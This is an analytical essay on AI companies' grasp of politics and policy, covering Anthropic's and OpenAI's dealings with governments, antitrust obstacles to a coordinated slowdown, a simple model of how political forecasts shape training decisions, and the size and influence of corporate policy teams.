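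This excuse gets weaker with time, because Hall's proposal has been public since January. Anthropic has since let in evaluators, who can inspect and publish findings but can't delay a release. Amodei would give the power to block a model to government rather than a private board. That preference is defensible because nobody elects a private board, but it also leaves Anthropic freer until Congress acts. Hall puts the risk of catastrophe lower than most of the people who wrote the constitution probably do, and he says he is holding them to their own fears rather than his.

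### A deal that voters hadn't asked for

Hall's second objection, about jobs, is that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to write a new social contract before the public has organised to demand one. Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within five years. Both companies have published plans for sharing the gains from AI, as Hall describes in an introduction reprinted in Reason's *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*.

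Saunders gives three reasons for thinking this can't work. People harmed by a change usually extract a settlement from the powerful, and one that the powerful hand down is easy to take back. The public also has no representative yet who could accept the companies' offer and hold them to it. Finally, the companies have designed their plans for today's politics, but voters would want much harsher terms if unemployment reached 10 per cent.

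Hall also thinks the backlash hadn't arrived when he wrote in May. When a Fox poll asked people to name their biggest concern in their own words, fewer than 1 per cent mentioned AI. Historically, when unemployment rises by one percentage point, the governing party's share of the vote falls by about one point. At that rate, a two-point rise would turn a 51 to 49 win into a 49 to 51 defeat. Hall therefore expects a revolt when unemployment has risen by about two points and voters have a clear story that AI is to blame.

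By October, Curi could cite a poll in which most Americans called AI bad for society. The poll supports the executives who expected public anger, but it doesn't refute Hall, because people can dislike AI and still vote based on food prices.

Amodei's own reading of voters is more doubtful. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he treats hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI. Saunders reports that the writer Matt Yglesias thinks it looks just like local opposition to any other large building project. Residents who complain about noise and electricity prices may simply be worried about noise and electricity prices. Polls comparing attitudes to data centres and warehouses could settle the matter, but Amodei cites none. This is the clearest case of epistemic trespassing in his essays, though a small one.

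The companies may have understood the politics of jobs better than Hall allows. A company that expects harsh demands later has good reason to offer a modest deal now, and doing so is a strategy based on a fairly accurate forecast. Amodei's June proposals, like Hall's, start with better measurement of job losses. Hall would add promises that take effect automatically when the losses reach a preset level, which would make it harder for a company to back out.

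### Red lines at the Pentagon

Early in 2026 Anthropic had a dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, over how it could use Claude. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that a hostile state might exploit.

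OpenAI then signed its own deal. Boaz Barak, a researcher there, defended it in a personal capacity in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026). He writes that the contract prohibits domestic mass surveillance and using OpenAI's models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. He calls the possible action against Anthropic "terrible". He thinks people paid too much attention to the legal wording, and that the important things are a shared understanding with the department and the technical safeguards OpenAI builds.

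A commenter under the post replied that contracts exist for the times when a shared understanding breaks down. OpenAI had announced that it could end the agreement if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract". But the commenter quoted Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert, who says that, with limited exceptions, a contractor can't simply terminate a government contract because the government is in breach. OpenAI might have negotiated broader rights, but outsiders couldn't see the full contract. Barak answered that the dispute was very unlikely to reach court, and that a court case would at least expose the surveillance.

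If OpenAI had no special termination clause, then in its announcement it applied a rule that holds between private companies to the government. That would be a clear case of limited understanding, but the claim would also have reassured worried employees, so ignorance isn't the only possible explanation.

Anthropic's side of the dispute looks more like a disagreement about values. By May the Pentagon had a deal with eight large technology companies but not with Anthropic, which was fighting the department in a federal appeals court. Anthropic could have ended the dispute by giving way. Its leaders may not have foreseen how far the government would go, but many political specialists would also have been surprised that it threatened an American company with such a label. Microsoft, former defence officials and the American Civil Liberties Union filed briefs in the case.

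### Nineteen days in June

Amodei opens *Policy on the AI Exponential* by comparing political institutions, which he thought too slow for AI, to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. The essay was online by 10 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

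Amodei had foreseen part of this. The blocking power he had asked for covered only four kinds of risk and included protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". But he seems to have underrated how much the executive branch could already do without Congress. Legislation is slow, as he wrote, but an agency can act overnight under a broad old law. He had less excuse for missing this after the quarrel with the Pentagon.

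The episode also complicates Hall's complaint that nobody could check Anthropic, because the government could, though not in the way he had in mind. The Institute for Law & AI objects to officials using powers not designed for frontier AI, with no due process for the company, and wants Congress to fix the problem quickly. Fixing it would serve both Anthropic's interest and good constitutional design.

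Amodei says that parts of the government have treated Anthropic with hostility partly because it fought for regulation. That's a flattering explanation, and he doesn't say which incidents he means. If it's true, he understood that his policy had opponents and accepted the consequences of pursuing it.

### What Anthropic got right

Anthropic's record in state capitals and in Congress is better than the events of October suggested. In 2025 the Senate considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei publicly opposed the ban, arguing that AI would change too fast, and asked for a national transparency standard instead. The ban failed in the Senate that July (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The vote was 99 to 1, so one company's opposition can't have decided it, but Anthropic had taken the winning side early.

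The transparency rules he asked for became law in California that September as SB 53. Anthropic also backed similar laws in New York and Illinois, and Amodei says that passing SB 53 helped the company press for stronger bills in five more states. This is his account of his own success, and other people worked on those bills. Still, a company with no understanding of politics would be unlikely to back successful bills so often.

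Amodei's account of SB 1047 is the best evidence of his political judgement. Many safety advocates expected the bill to pass. Amodei says that Anthropic quickly concluded the governor would almost certainly veto it unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, and that all of them hated the bill. He tried to soften their opposition with amendments and failed. The governor did veto the bill. Amodei gave this account two years later, when the outcome was known, but Anthropic proposed its amendments before the veto. He applied the same lesson to SB 53, whose author made compromises to stop a second large company from opposing it.

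An AI leader who knows what can pass in California may still fail in Washington. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published the day after *Part 2*, reported a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

In his December post, as translated by 凤凰网, Amodei also asks critics not to dismiss his views as self-interest, because he says training and releasing models has taught him how rules work in practice. His example is whether the government should be able to block a model at will or should have to justify itself, for instance to a court. He argues that agencies are more careful when they must defend their decisions. Agencies that can block at will may grow lax, in his view, because nobody forces them to be rigorous, even though that power sounds stricter.

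The argument is a good one, but it is about administrative law rather than training models, and scholars of administrative law have found evidence against it. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst showed that the US car safety regulator, after losing in court, largely gave up writing new safety standards and turned to recalling defective cars. Having to answer to judges can make a regulator timid as well as more rigorous. Amodei may be right about AI, but he'd need to explain why his regulator wouldn't respond as the car safety regulator did.

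## How does a poor grasp of policy distort a company's view of risk?

The danger of training a new model depends partly on what rivals, lawmakers and foreign governments do. A wrong idea about courts or regulators therefore does little harm in an essay, but more when a company relies on it to decide whether to train its next model.

### Two leaders who agree about the machine

Take an invented company that is deciding whether to hold back its next model. Its scientists put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if every company races, 9 per cent if this company alone holds back, and 4 per cent if it holds back and the others follow. Call the probability that the others follow p. If the company holds back, the risk in per cent is

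4p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 5p

If the company holds back, the risk is 1 + 5p percentage points lower than if it races. But delay loses the company sales and keeps useful products from the public. Suppose its leader would accept these losses only to remove more than 2 percentage points of risk. She should then hold back only if 1 + 5p is greater than 2, which means p is above 0.2.

Suppose two leaders accept all of these figures. One puts p at 0.05, so she expects holding back to remove 1.25 points of risk, and she races. The other puts p at 0.4, so he expects holding back to remove 3 points, and he does hold back. They are equally afraid of AI and disagree only about how other people will behave, which no test of the model could settle. An outsider might still conclude from the first leader's choice that she doesn't believe her own warnings.

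### Would the others follow?

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute published an essay saying the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who gave a slowdown "zero chance" because Elon Musk would never agree to one. He may still be right about Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call in September but promised nothing. But his estimate was too confident for the industry as a whole, given the delay at Anthropic and the pauses at OpenAI.

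Even rivals willing to join a pause might not be legally allowed to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts condemn the agreement without hearing any justification. A joint pause looks a lot like such an agreement. A safety defence might also fail. When an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

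The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement to challenge. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct pact. But Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause hold, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, also prove that an agreement exists.

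Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that Amodei thought companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on the pace of AI development, while Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, using the companies' public statements as evidence of an illegal agreement. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) says the alleged harm fell on paid subscribers.

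Specialists disagree as well. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than talk of a waiver suggests. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were divided over whether existing law is enough. So neither chief executive has made an obvious mistake, but their guesses could lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the two invented leaders both put the chance that rivals would want to follow at 80 per cent. Then p is 0.4 for the leader who thinks there is an even chance that the law would let them, and 0.05 for the one who puts that chance at one in sixteen.

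Congress could remove the problem by requiring companies to stop at a given level of danger, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. In June Felstead saw no sign of such a law. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk that lawmakers would probably avoid the issue until the midterm elections and then feel they had to act in 2027. The government might also be reluctant to slow an industry that so much wealth depends on. About 40 per cent of the US stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

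China may matter even more. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the June essay implies that both the United States and China would have to take part. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the proposal an extremely complex form of arms control. But American companies could have some effect without a treaty. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. If that is right, a leader who expects China to keep its present speed while America slows down overestimates how much China would gain on the United States.

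Amodei's judgement of the public also affected what he recommended. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that alarmist voices had made a backlash inevitable in 2023 and 2024, and that the issue had become polarised and therefore gridlocked. This was one of his reasons for asking for only limited rules in January 2026. By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down. The technical evidence had changed, but he was also taking a bigger political risk.

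### The offer missing in February

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training and gave a reason not to stop alone. But a company can also offer to stop if its rivals verifiably stop too. Anthropic's announcement of the new policy (2026) contained no such offer, though it distinguished what the company would do regardless of others from what it recommended for the whole industry. The June essay came close to making the offer. Felstead quotes its statement that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner".

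In the invented example, this option would change the pessimist's decision. If rivals refuse her offer, she carries on as before and loses nothing. If they accept, the risk falls by 6 points and she gives up something she values at 2 points, so she gains 4. If p is the chance that they accept, the offer is worth 4p, or 0.2 points even when p is only 0.05. Holding back alone would leave her 0.75 points worse off than racing, so she was right to reject it, but she wrongly concluded that racing was the only option left.

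This assumes that rivals would respond to an offer as readily as to a company that has already stopped, which they may not. Until somebody can verify a pause, rivals have little reason to believe an offer. Making one is still an option, and so is a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) set out a draft treaty before Anthropic rewrote its policy. A leader may think a treaty has almost no chance of adoption, but she should consider one before concluding that, and most company plans leave it out.

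### A race the companies helped to start

Companies often describe the race with China as a fact they have to accept. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note that Altman and Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states. OpenAI has also cited the race to argue against particular regulations, including rules on using copyrighted material.

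Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still find that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They warn that an American effort to get there first could provoke such a race and raise the risk of war and of losing control of AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who goes further and says that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as "a fiction". He thinks the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

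The companies helped to spread this story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on its writer's research with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, describes the biggest AI companies promoting it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Altman's unsupported claim to intelligence officials about a Chinese "Manhattan Project" was an early example. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an American "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the Trump administration later put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms-race story a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it wins them government patronage.

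This is good evidence that the companies promoted the belief, but weaker evidence that they caused it, since American officials had other reasons to worry about China. The word "fiction" also goes too far if it suggests that China isn't competing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a trillion-yuan investment announcement by the Bank of China, and a country can be close behind in AI without aiming for superintelligence. The critics' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two of them wrote both papers on racing.

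A company misjudges risk when it treats a policy it helped to shape as fixed. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and praises export controls for protecting their advantage. In his September essay, Amodei called for coordination with authoritarian governments, but he also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

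He could defend asking for both, because a larger American lead would leave more time for a slowdown. But if he now thinks China is unlikely to cooperate, his own request is one of the reasons.

Companies shape laws at home as well. Amodei predicted that California's SB 1047 would be vetoed unless a large AI company stayed neutral, so the bill's chances depended on what companies said about it. The AI Now Institute says Anthropic first opposed the bill and then gave it hedged support, writing to the governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but "we are not certain of this". Anthropic may have been right about both the bill and the governor. A firmer letter might still have made the veto slightly less likely, though it probably mattered more that much larger companies opposed the bill.

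The same is true of p. A leader who announces that nobody will ever slow down gives her rivals a reason not to slow down either. If ten companies each race because they expect the other nine to race, all ten forecasts will come true, even if every company would have preferred to stop.

### Waiting for governments

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, relied on outside help. The company expected its most capable future models to need protection that no single developer could manage. It hoped that by then the world would clearly see the dangers and governments would help put the safeguards in place. In February 2026 it acknowledged that government action had "moved slowly" and that Washington now put competitiveness and growth first.

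A company that counts on a law being passed can badly underestimate its own risk. Suppose a law would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 4. If the company thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the law will arrive in time, it will put the overall risk at 5.2 per cent. If the real chance of the law is only 10 per cent, the overall risk is 9.4 per cent. The company would then underestimate the risk by more than four percentage points, even if it had tested its models perfectly.

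Anthropic only called it a hope and gave no probability, so it may never have been as confident as the company in this example. Some rules did come, and California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic counts as a success of its policy. But a published framework doesn't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

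A company can make the opposite mistake by assuming that government will do nothing. Officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models four months after it complained that government was slow.

### Unemployment without politics

Amodei's warning that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent leaves out much of what would happen before unemployment got that high. Leicht, like Andrew Hall, expects a political reaction much earlier. He told ChinaTalk that even a small, concentrated loss of jobs could become a national issue. Job losses among young graduates would have an especially strong political effect, because so many voters have children who hope for the same careers.

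Leicht goes too far in doubting that any Western democracy has worked properly with 20 per cent unemployment. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that parts of Europe had lived with it for about a decade. Leicht is more convincing on the narrower point that voters and lawmakers will respond before unemployment gets that high, and that their response will affect whether it does.

The response could also make things worse. Leicht's example is Germany, where strong job protection made companies reluctant to hire people they couldn't later dismiss. This protection suited an economy that improved its cars a little each year, but when electric cars arrived, workers and money couldn't move easily to new firms. Job protection also does little for workers whose employer goes bankrupt. Leicht thinks the American tax system already favours spending on AI over hiring people, which would speed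 up job losses even without a new law.

Amodei may mean that unemployment could reach 20 per cent unless somebody acts, and the June proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggest that he does. If so, leaving out the politics is reasonable, because he is trying to get people to act. The omission becomes an error when a company uses the same figure to predict what will happen or to choose between policies, because a hiring subsidy and a ban on dismissals could lead to very different levels of unemployment in ten years.

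Forecasts of catastrophe can have the same gap. The meaning of the 10 per cent figure in the invented example depends on whether it allows for governments shutting down dangerous models after a first serious accident or assumes that they will do nothing. Two people may quote the same number without noticing that they disagree completely about how governments would respond.

### A guess that nobody tests

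A leader who wants to keep building has a motive to adjust whichever estimate people are least likely to challenge. Suppose the evidence, fairly weighed, puts p at 0.4, so she ought to hold back. She could justify building anyway by deciding that a joint slowdown would leave the risk above 6.5 per cent, rather than at the 4 per cent her scientists estimate, but they would ask for her evidence. It's easier to lower p to 0.15, because nobody at the company can prove her wrong and plenty of sensible people think rivals never cooperate.

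If she acts on a low p and races, nobody learns whether the others would have slowed down too, so she can't find out whether her estimate was right. A wrong claim about a model may be exposed in the next round of tests, but a wrong claim about a slowdown that never happened can last for years. Being wrong about p therefore has few consequences for her, and in the simple model of convenient belief, the same temptation can then shift her estimate further.

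Other interests encourage different beliefs. A campaigner for a pause would like p to be high. A company that wants relief from antitrust law benefits from believing that the law forbids any useful cooperation. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to let them slow down together. The administration saw the request as an attempt to protect the companies from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse". That may be true of some of the companies, but the consumers' lawsuit gives even a sincere executive a reason to ask for protection.

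### When governments defer to engineers

Governments could correct these errors, since they know more than any company about how laws pass and how foreign states bargain. In August 2023, *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, a commentary in the Mercatus Center's magazine, Discourse, argued that officials were instead handing AI policy to technologists and neglecting other kinds of expertise. Its author, Mittelsteadt (2023), himself a computer scientist, counted only four people with nontechnical backgrounds among the 26 members of the White House's AI advisory committee.

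He gives examples of politicians quickly taking up companies' ideas. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman proposed licensing powerful models, and that same month Pennsylvania legislators introduced a bill to study the idea. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had favoured light regulation until he met the heads of the leading AI companies. His government then began to talk about AI risk much as they did. The timing suggests influence but doesn't prove it, and Sunak might have changed his mind for good reasons.

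Mittelsteadt's most detailed case is a task force that Congress set up to plan a shared national computing resource for AI researchers. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page report explained in detail how to run the resource, but included only two paragraphs on whether the cost of computing kept smaller players out of AI, which was the problem the resource was supposed to solve. That is a question for economists, and Mittelsteadt says market research shows that in most cases the cost didn't keep them out. This part of his argument looks weaker in 2026, when Axios calls the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, but the task force should still have examined the question.

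Washington has deferred to the industry more selectively since he wrote. It accepted the industry's account of a race with China but rejected the calls for a slowdown and the request for an exemption. A government that accepts only the claims it likes doesn't correct the industry's errors, and it can repeat them to the companies as facts. AI companies told officials that America had to win a race, officials made winning a priority, and in February Anthropic listed an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons for promising less. Anthropic did less than most of its rivals to create that climate, but its arguments about staying ahead of China helped support the case for speed.

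### Isn't the technical uncertainty much bigger?

A skeptic might say that this matters little because nobody knows how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe could be anywhere from nearly zero to 50 per cent, arguing over whether p is 0.05 or 0.4 seems like a distraction.

In the invented example, this objection is right when the risk is high enough or low enough for the technical estimate alone to decide what the company should do. Suppose the harm from delay stays at 2 points while the three risks rise or fall in proportion. If the risk from racing is above 20 per cent, a company that holds back alone removes more than 2 points of risk, so it should hold back whatever the others do. If the risk from racing is below about 3.3 per cent, even a slowdown that everyone joins removes less than 2 points, so the company should carry on.

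Between 3.3 and 20 per cent, the decision depends on p. Many informed people give estimates in that range, including the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey. Assuming a different loss from delay would move the limits, but within some range, people who agree about AI should still act differently if they disagree about politics.

The two kinds of uncertainty also affect each other. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either, so the company had a weak case for asking governments to act. How strong that case has to be is a political question. A legislature that needs only a reasonable suspicion might have acted on those results, while one that demands proof would wait.

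Some of the political questions are also quicker to investigate. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to learn more about the biological risk, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Finding out what kind of pause the antitrust agencies would tolerate shouldn't take as long. Felstead reports that the Justice Department and the FTC have opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and that several submissions have already raised joint safety work by AI companies.

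## Who does policy work inside AI companies, and what has it changed?

Frontier AI companies employ people who could tell them what the antitrust agencies might tolerate, or how soon voters would react to job losses. But a company can hire many policy specialists and still make its biggest decisions without asking any of them, so their effect on decisions matters more than their number.

### Counting the policy workers

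Corporate policy staff are hard to count because US disclosure rules cover only lobbyists, and most policy staff don't lobby officials directly. In *Investing in Political Expertise*, Hall and Sun (2026) estimated their number from the LinkedIn profiles of about 100 million workers. Hall is the Stanford political economist who criticised Claude's constitution.

Hall and Sun began by searching job titles for words such as "policy", "government" and "public affairs". This produced 1.56 million positions, which was far too many, because it included jobs such as "government contract manager" that don't involve policy work. To correct this, they used the text of more than 100,000 job listings. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, read about 46,000 descriptions and decide which were policy jobs, then classified 500 of them by hand and agreed with the model on 95.8 per cent. Titles were a poor guide.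 Of the listings with "government affairs" in the title, 94 per cent described policy jobs, compared with 43 per cent of those that just had "policy". They then estimated how likely each LinkedIn position was to be a policy job, given its title, industry, company size and year, and added up the probabilities.

They estimated that the United States has about 259,000 policy workers and that the same companies have about 12,900 lobbyists, a ratio of 20 to 1. Excluding jobs devoted to regulatory compliance reduces the number of policy workers to about 167,000. Their summary uses this lower figure to estimate that policy teams are "very roughly" 13 times larger than lobbying teams.

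The national ratio of 13 policy workers per lobbyist is a poor guide to the balance at any one company, because the ratio inside a typical company is much smaller. The average company had 1.5 policy workers and 0.68 lobbyists, the average Fortune 100 company had about 52 and 18, and Meta had about 126 and 64. An outside lobbyist with ten clients may count once in the national total but ten times in the company averages, which would explain part of the difference. Hall and Sun also can't see how much time policy workers spend on politics.

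According to Hall and Sun, policy teams follow new laws, advise managers on which ones to support, prepare the research that lobbyists use, and steer products away from designs that would cause a political backlash. Much of this description comes from their own experience of working in companies. For firmer evidence, they had Google's Gemini sort the policy listings by main task:

| Main task | Share of listings |
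|---|---|
| Regulatory compliance | 42.0% |
| Persuading policymakers | 15.7% |
| Policy research | 15.2% |
| Persuading the press, communities and others | 3.8% |
| Advising product teams | 2.6% |
| Writing the company's own policies | 0.5% |
| Not policy work after all | 20.3% |

Only about 3 per cent of the listings were mainly for advising product teams or writing company policy, the two tasks most likely to change what a company builds. That figure may undercount such work, because Gemini had to give each job a single category and researchers and lobbyists surely advise their bosses too. Still, most corporate policy work consists of obeying rules, studying them or trying to influence them. If AI companies resemble other companies, hiring more policy staff will change their influence on governments more than it changes their products.

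### Who does the work

Companies have to disclose what they spend on lobbying, and AI companies are spending more. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Hall and Sun found that companies that add lobbyists tend to add policy staff, so the AI companies' policy teams are probably growing too.

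Some of these people research governance, meaning how companies and states should control powerful AI. Allan Dafoe leads such work at Google DeepMind as director of frontier safety and governance (Oxford Martin School, *Allan Dafoe*). He was previously a professor at Yale, where he studied peace between great powers and how reputation and honour help cause wars. That research makes him well qualified to advise the company on whether its rivals would join a slowdown.

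Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. He left in October 2024, and OpenAI broke up his team. He has since founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

Anthropic has put much of its public research into the Anthropic Institute, which it set up in early 2026. Jack Clark, formerly OpenAI's policy director, leads it as Anthropic's head of public benefit, a title that also appears in ITU's *Jack Clark*. The institute began with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. They came from three teams that test how dangerous the company's models are, study how people use them, and measure their effect on jobs. A separate public policy team under Sarah Heck, a former White House official, promotes positions the company has already chosen, such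 as support for export controls.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, runs its relations with governments. The day before the November midterms, Politico published his memo on the 2028 presidential race. *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lehane compared backing a moratorium on data centres to the 2002 vote for war in Iraq. This may be shrewd advice for an ambitious Democrat, but OpenAI needs data centres and so has an interest in Democrats believing it.

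Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has a broader job than Lehane. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies and often criticises both the industry and the government. He started in July. According to Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball*, his team works on legislative proposals and "internal governance within the lab", and reports to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. In November OpenAI published his essay *The Silent Consensus* with a note that the views were his own.

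OpenAI may have miscalculated if it hired Ball for his connections. SmarterX summarises a New York Post report in which White House officials warned that the hire could damage the company's relations with the administration, and three of them said he had exaggerated his part in the administration's AI plan. The officials were anonymous and Ball had criticised their government, so their account of his record deserves caution. But their irritation is some evidence that OpenAI wanted his ideas as well as his contacts.

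OpenAI's other recent appointments look more like conventional government relations hires. In January it hired the lawyer Ann O'Leary as vice president of global policy, according to Jenner & Block's *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI* (2026). In November it appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, to advise it on national security. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company also hired three state policy specialists, including a former Obama administration official and a Republican who had worked for the speaker of Georgia's House.

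In Hall and Sun's data, fewer than 2 per cent of policy workers had worked in government, compared with nearly 70 per cent of lobbyists. The AI companies' best-known hires are more like the lobbyists, though that may be because journalists don't report it when companies hire junior analysts.

### A department for show

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations adopt structures because outsiders expect them, then keep those structures from affecting their everyday work. Sociologists call this decoupling. A company might appoint an ethics officer after a scandal, announce the appointment, and go on launching products as before. This can happen without anyone planning it. The chief executive may sincerely want the officer's advice but let her engineers skip meetings with the officer whenever a deadline is close.

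Walter Powell and Patricia Bromley later pointed out that a company can also carry out a policy faithfully without achieving its purpose. An AI company might complete a risk report for every model, as its rules require, but never delay a release because of one. Nobody could then tell from the number of reports whether they had made anyone safer.

Technology companies hired people to work on ethics before they hired for AI policy. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied employees responsible for making Silicon Valley companies more ethical. These "ethics owners" had to work within three beliefs their colleagues took for granted: that talented engineers can resolve ethical problems themselves, that more technology is the way to fix problems, and that the market limits what a company can do. An ethics owner was therefore most likely to succeed when proposing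 an inexpensive software tool, and least likely when advising the company not to build something.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed AI ethics workers and found that companies' policies, practices and results did not match. The companies organised work around product launches, so anyone who raised an ethical problem held up her colleagues. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and prevented harms are hard to measure. Companies also reorganised teams so often that ethics workers lost the contacts they relied on. As a result, individuals took a personal risk whenever they objected.

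Interviews with ethics workers are imperfect evidence because people tend to think their advice deserved more attention than it got, and a company may be right to overrule its ethics staff. But the pattern Ali describes has since been easy to find at AI companies. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing the safety report. OpenAI broke up Brundage's team five months after breaking up the team working on control of superhuman AI. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August to become chairman. Any adviser who had spent years earning his trust may now have to persuade someone else.

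### What policy staff have changed

Good evidence that a policy specialist changed a decision would be a record showing that the leaders wanted something else, that she gave her advice before they decided, and that they then followed it. Companies seldom publish such records, and most known cases lack evidence of at least one of these three things.

OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, an early language model, is one of the better examples of policy work influencing a company. OpenAI held back the largest version because it feared misuse, and released increasingly large versions over nine months. Clark and Brundage, who both worked on policy there, helped write the report explaining this staged release. OpenAI's researchers were worried too, so the policy staff may have organised the cautious release more than they caused it. The company also didn't keep to that view. In March 2025 it suggested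 that it had been too cautious with GPT-2, and Brundage publicly accused it of rewriting its history.

Dafoe, a scholar of war and peace, helped to shape one of the industry's main safety policies, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The framework sets out the abilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company should do about them. Dafoe was one of three people who signed its announcement in May 2024. His involvement does not show whether the framework has ever stopped or delayed a model.

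In a more recent case, Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would get an "adult mode" for erotic conversation. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed it. TechSpot, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI fired her in January after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination, and not because of any issue she had raised. She has called the accusation false. OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely in March, after two delays.

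Her side of the argument won, but it had a lot of help. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists three groups that objected. It also reports that OpenAI had shut down its video app, Sora, that week, so the company may simply have been cutting back. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* adds that OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the feature, and that the age-checking system mistook minors for adults about 12 per cent of the time. With 100 million under-age users a week, that could have let through about 12 million children, which might have made even a company with no policy staff hesitate.

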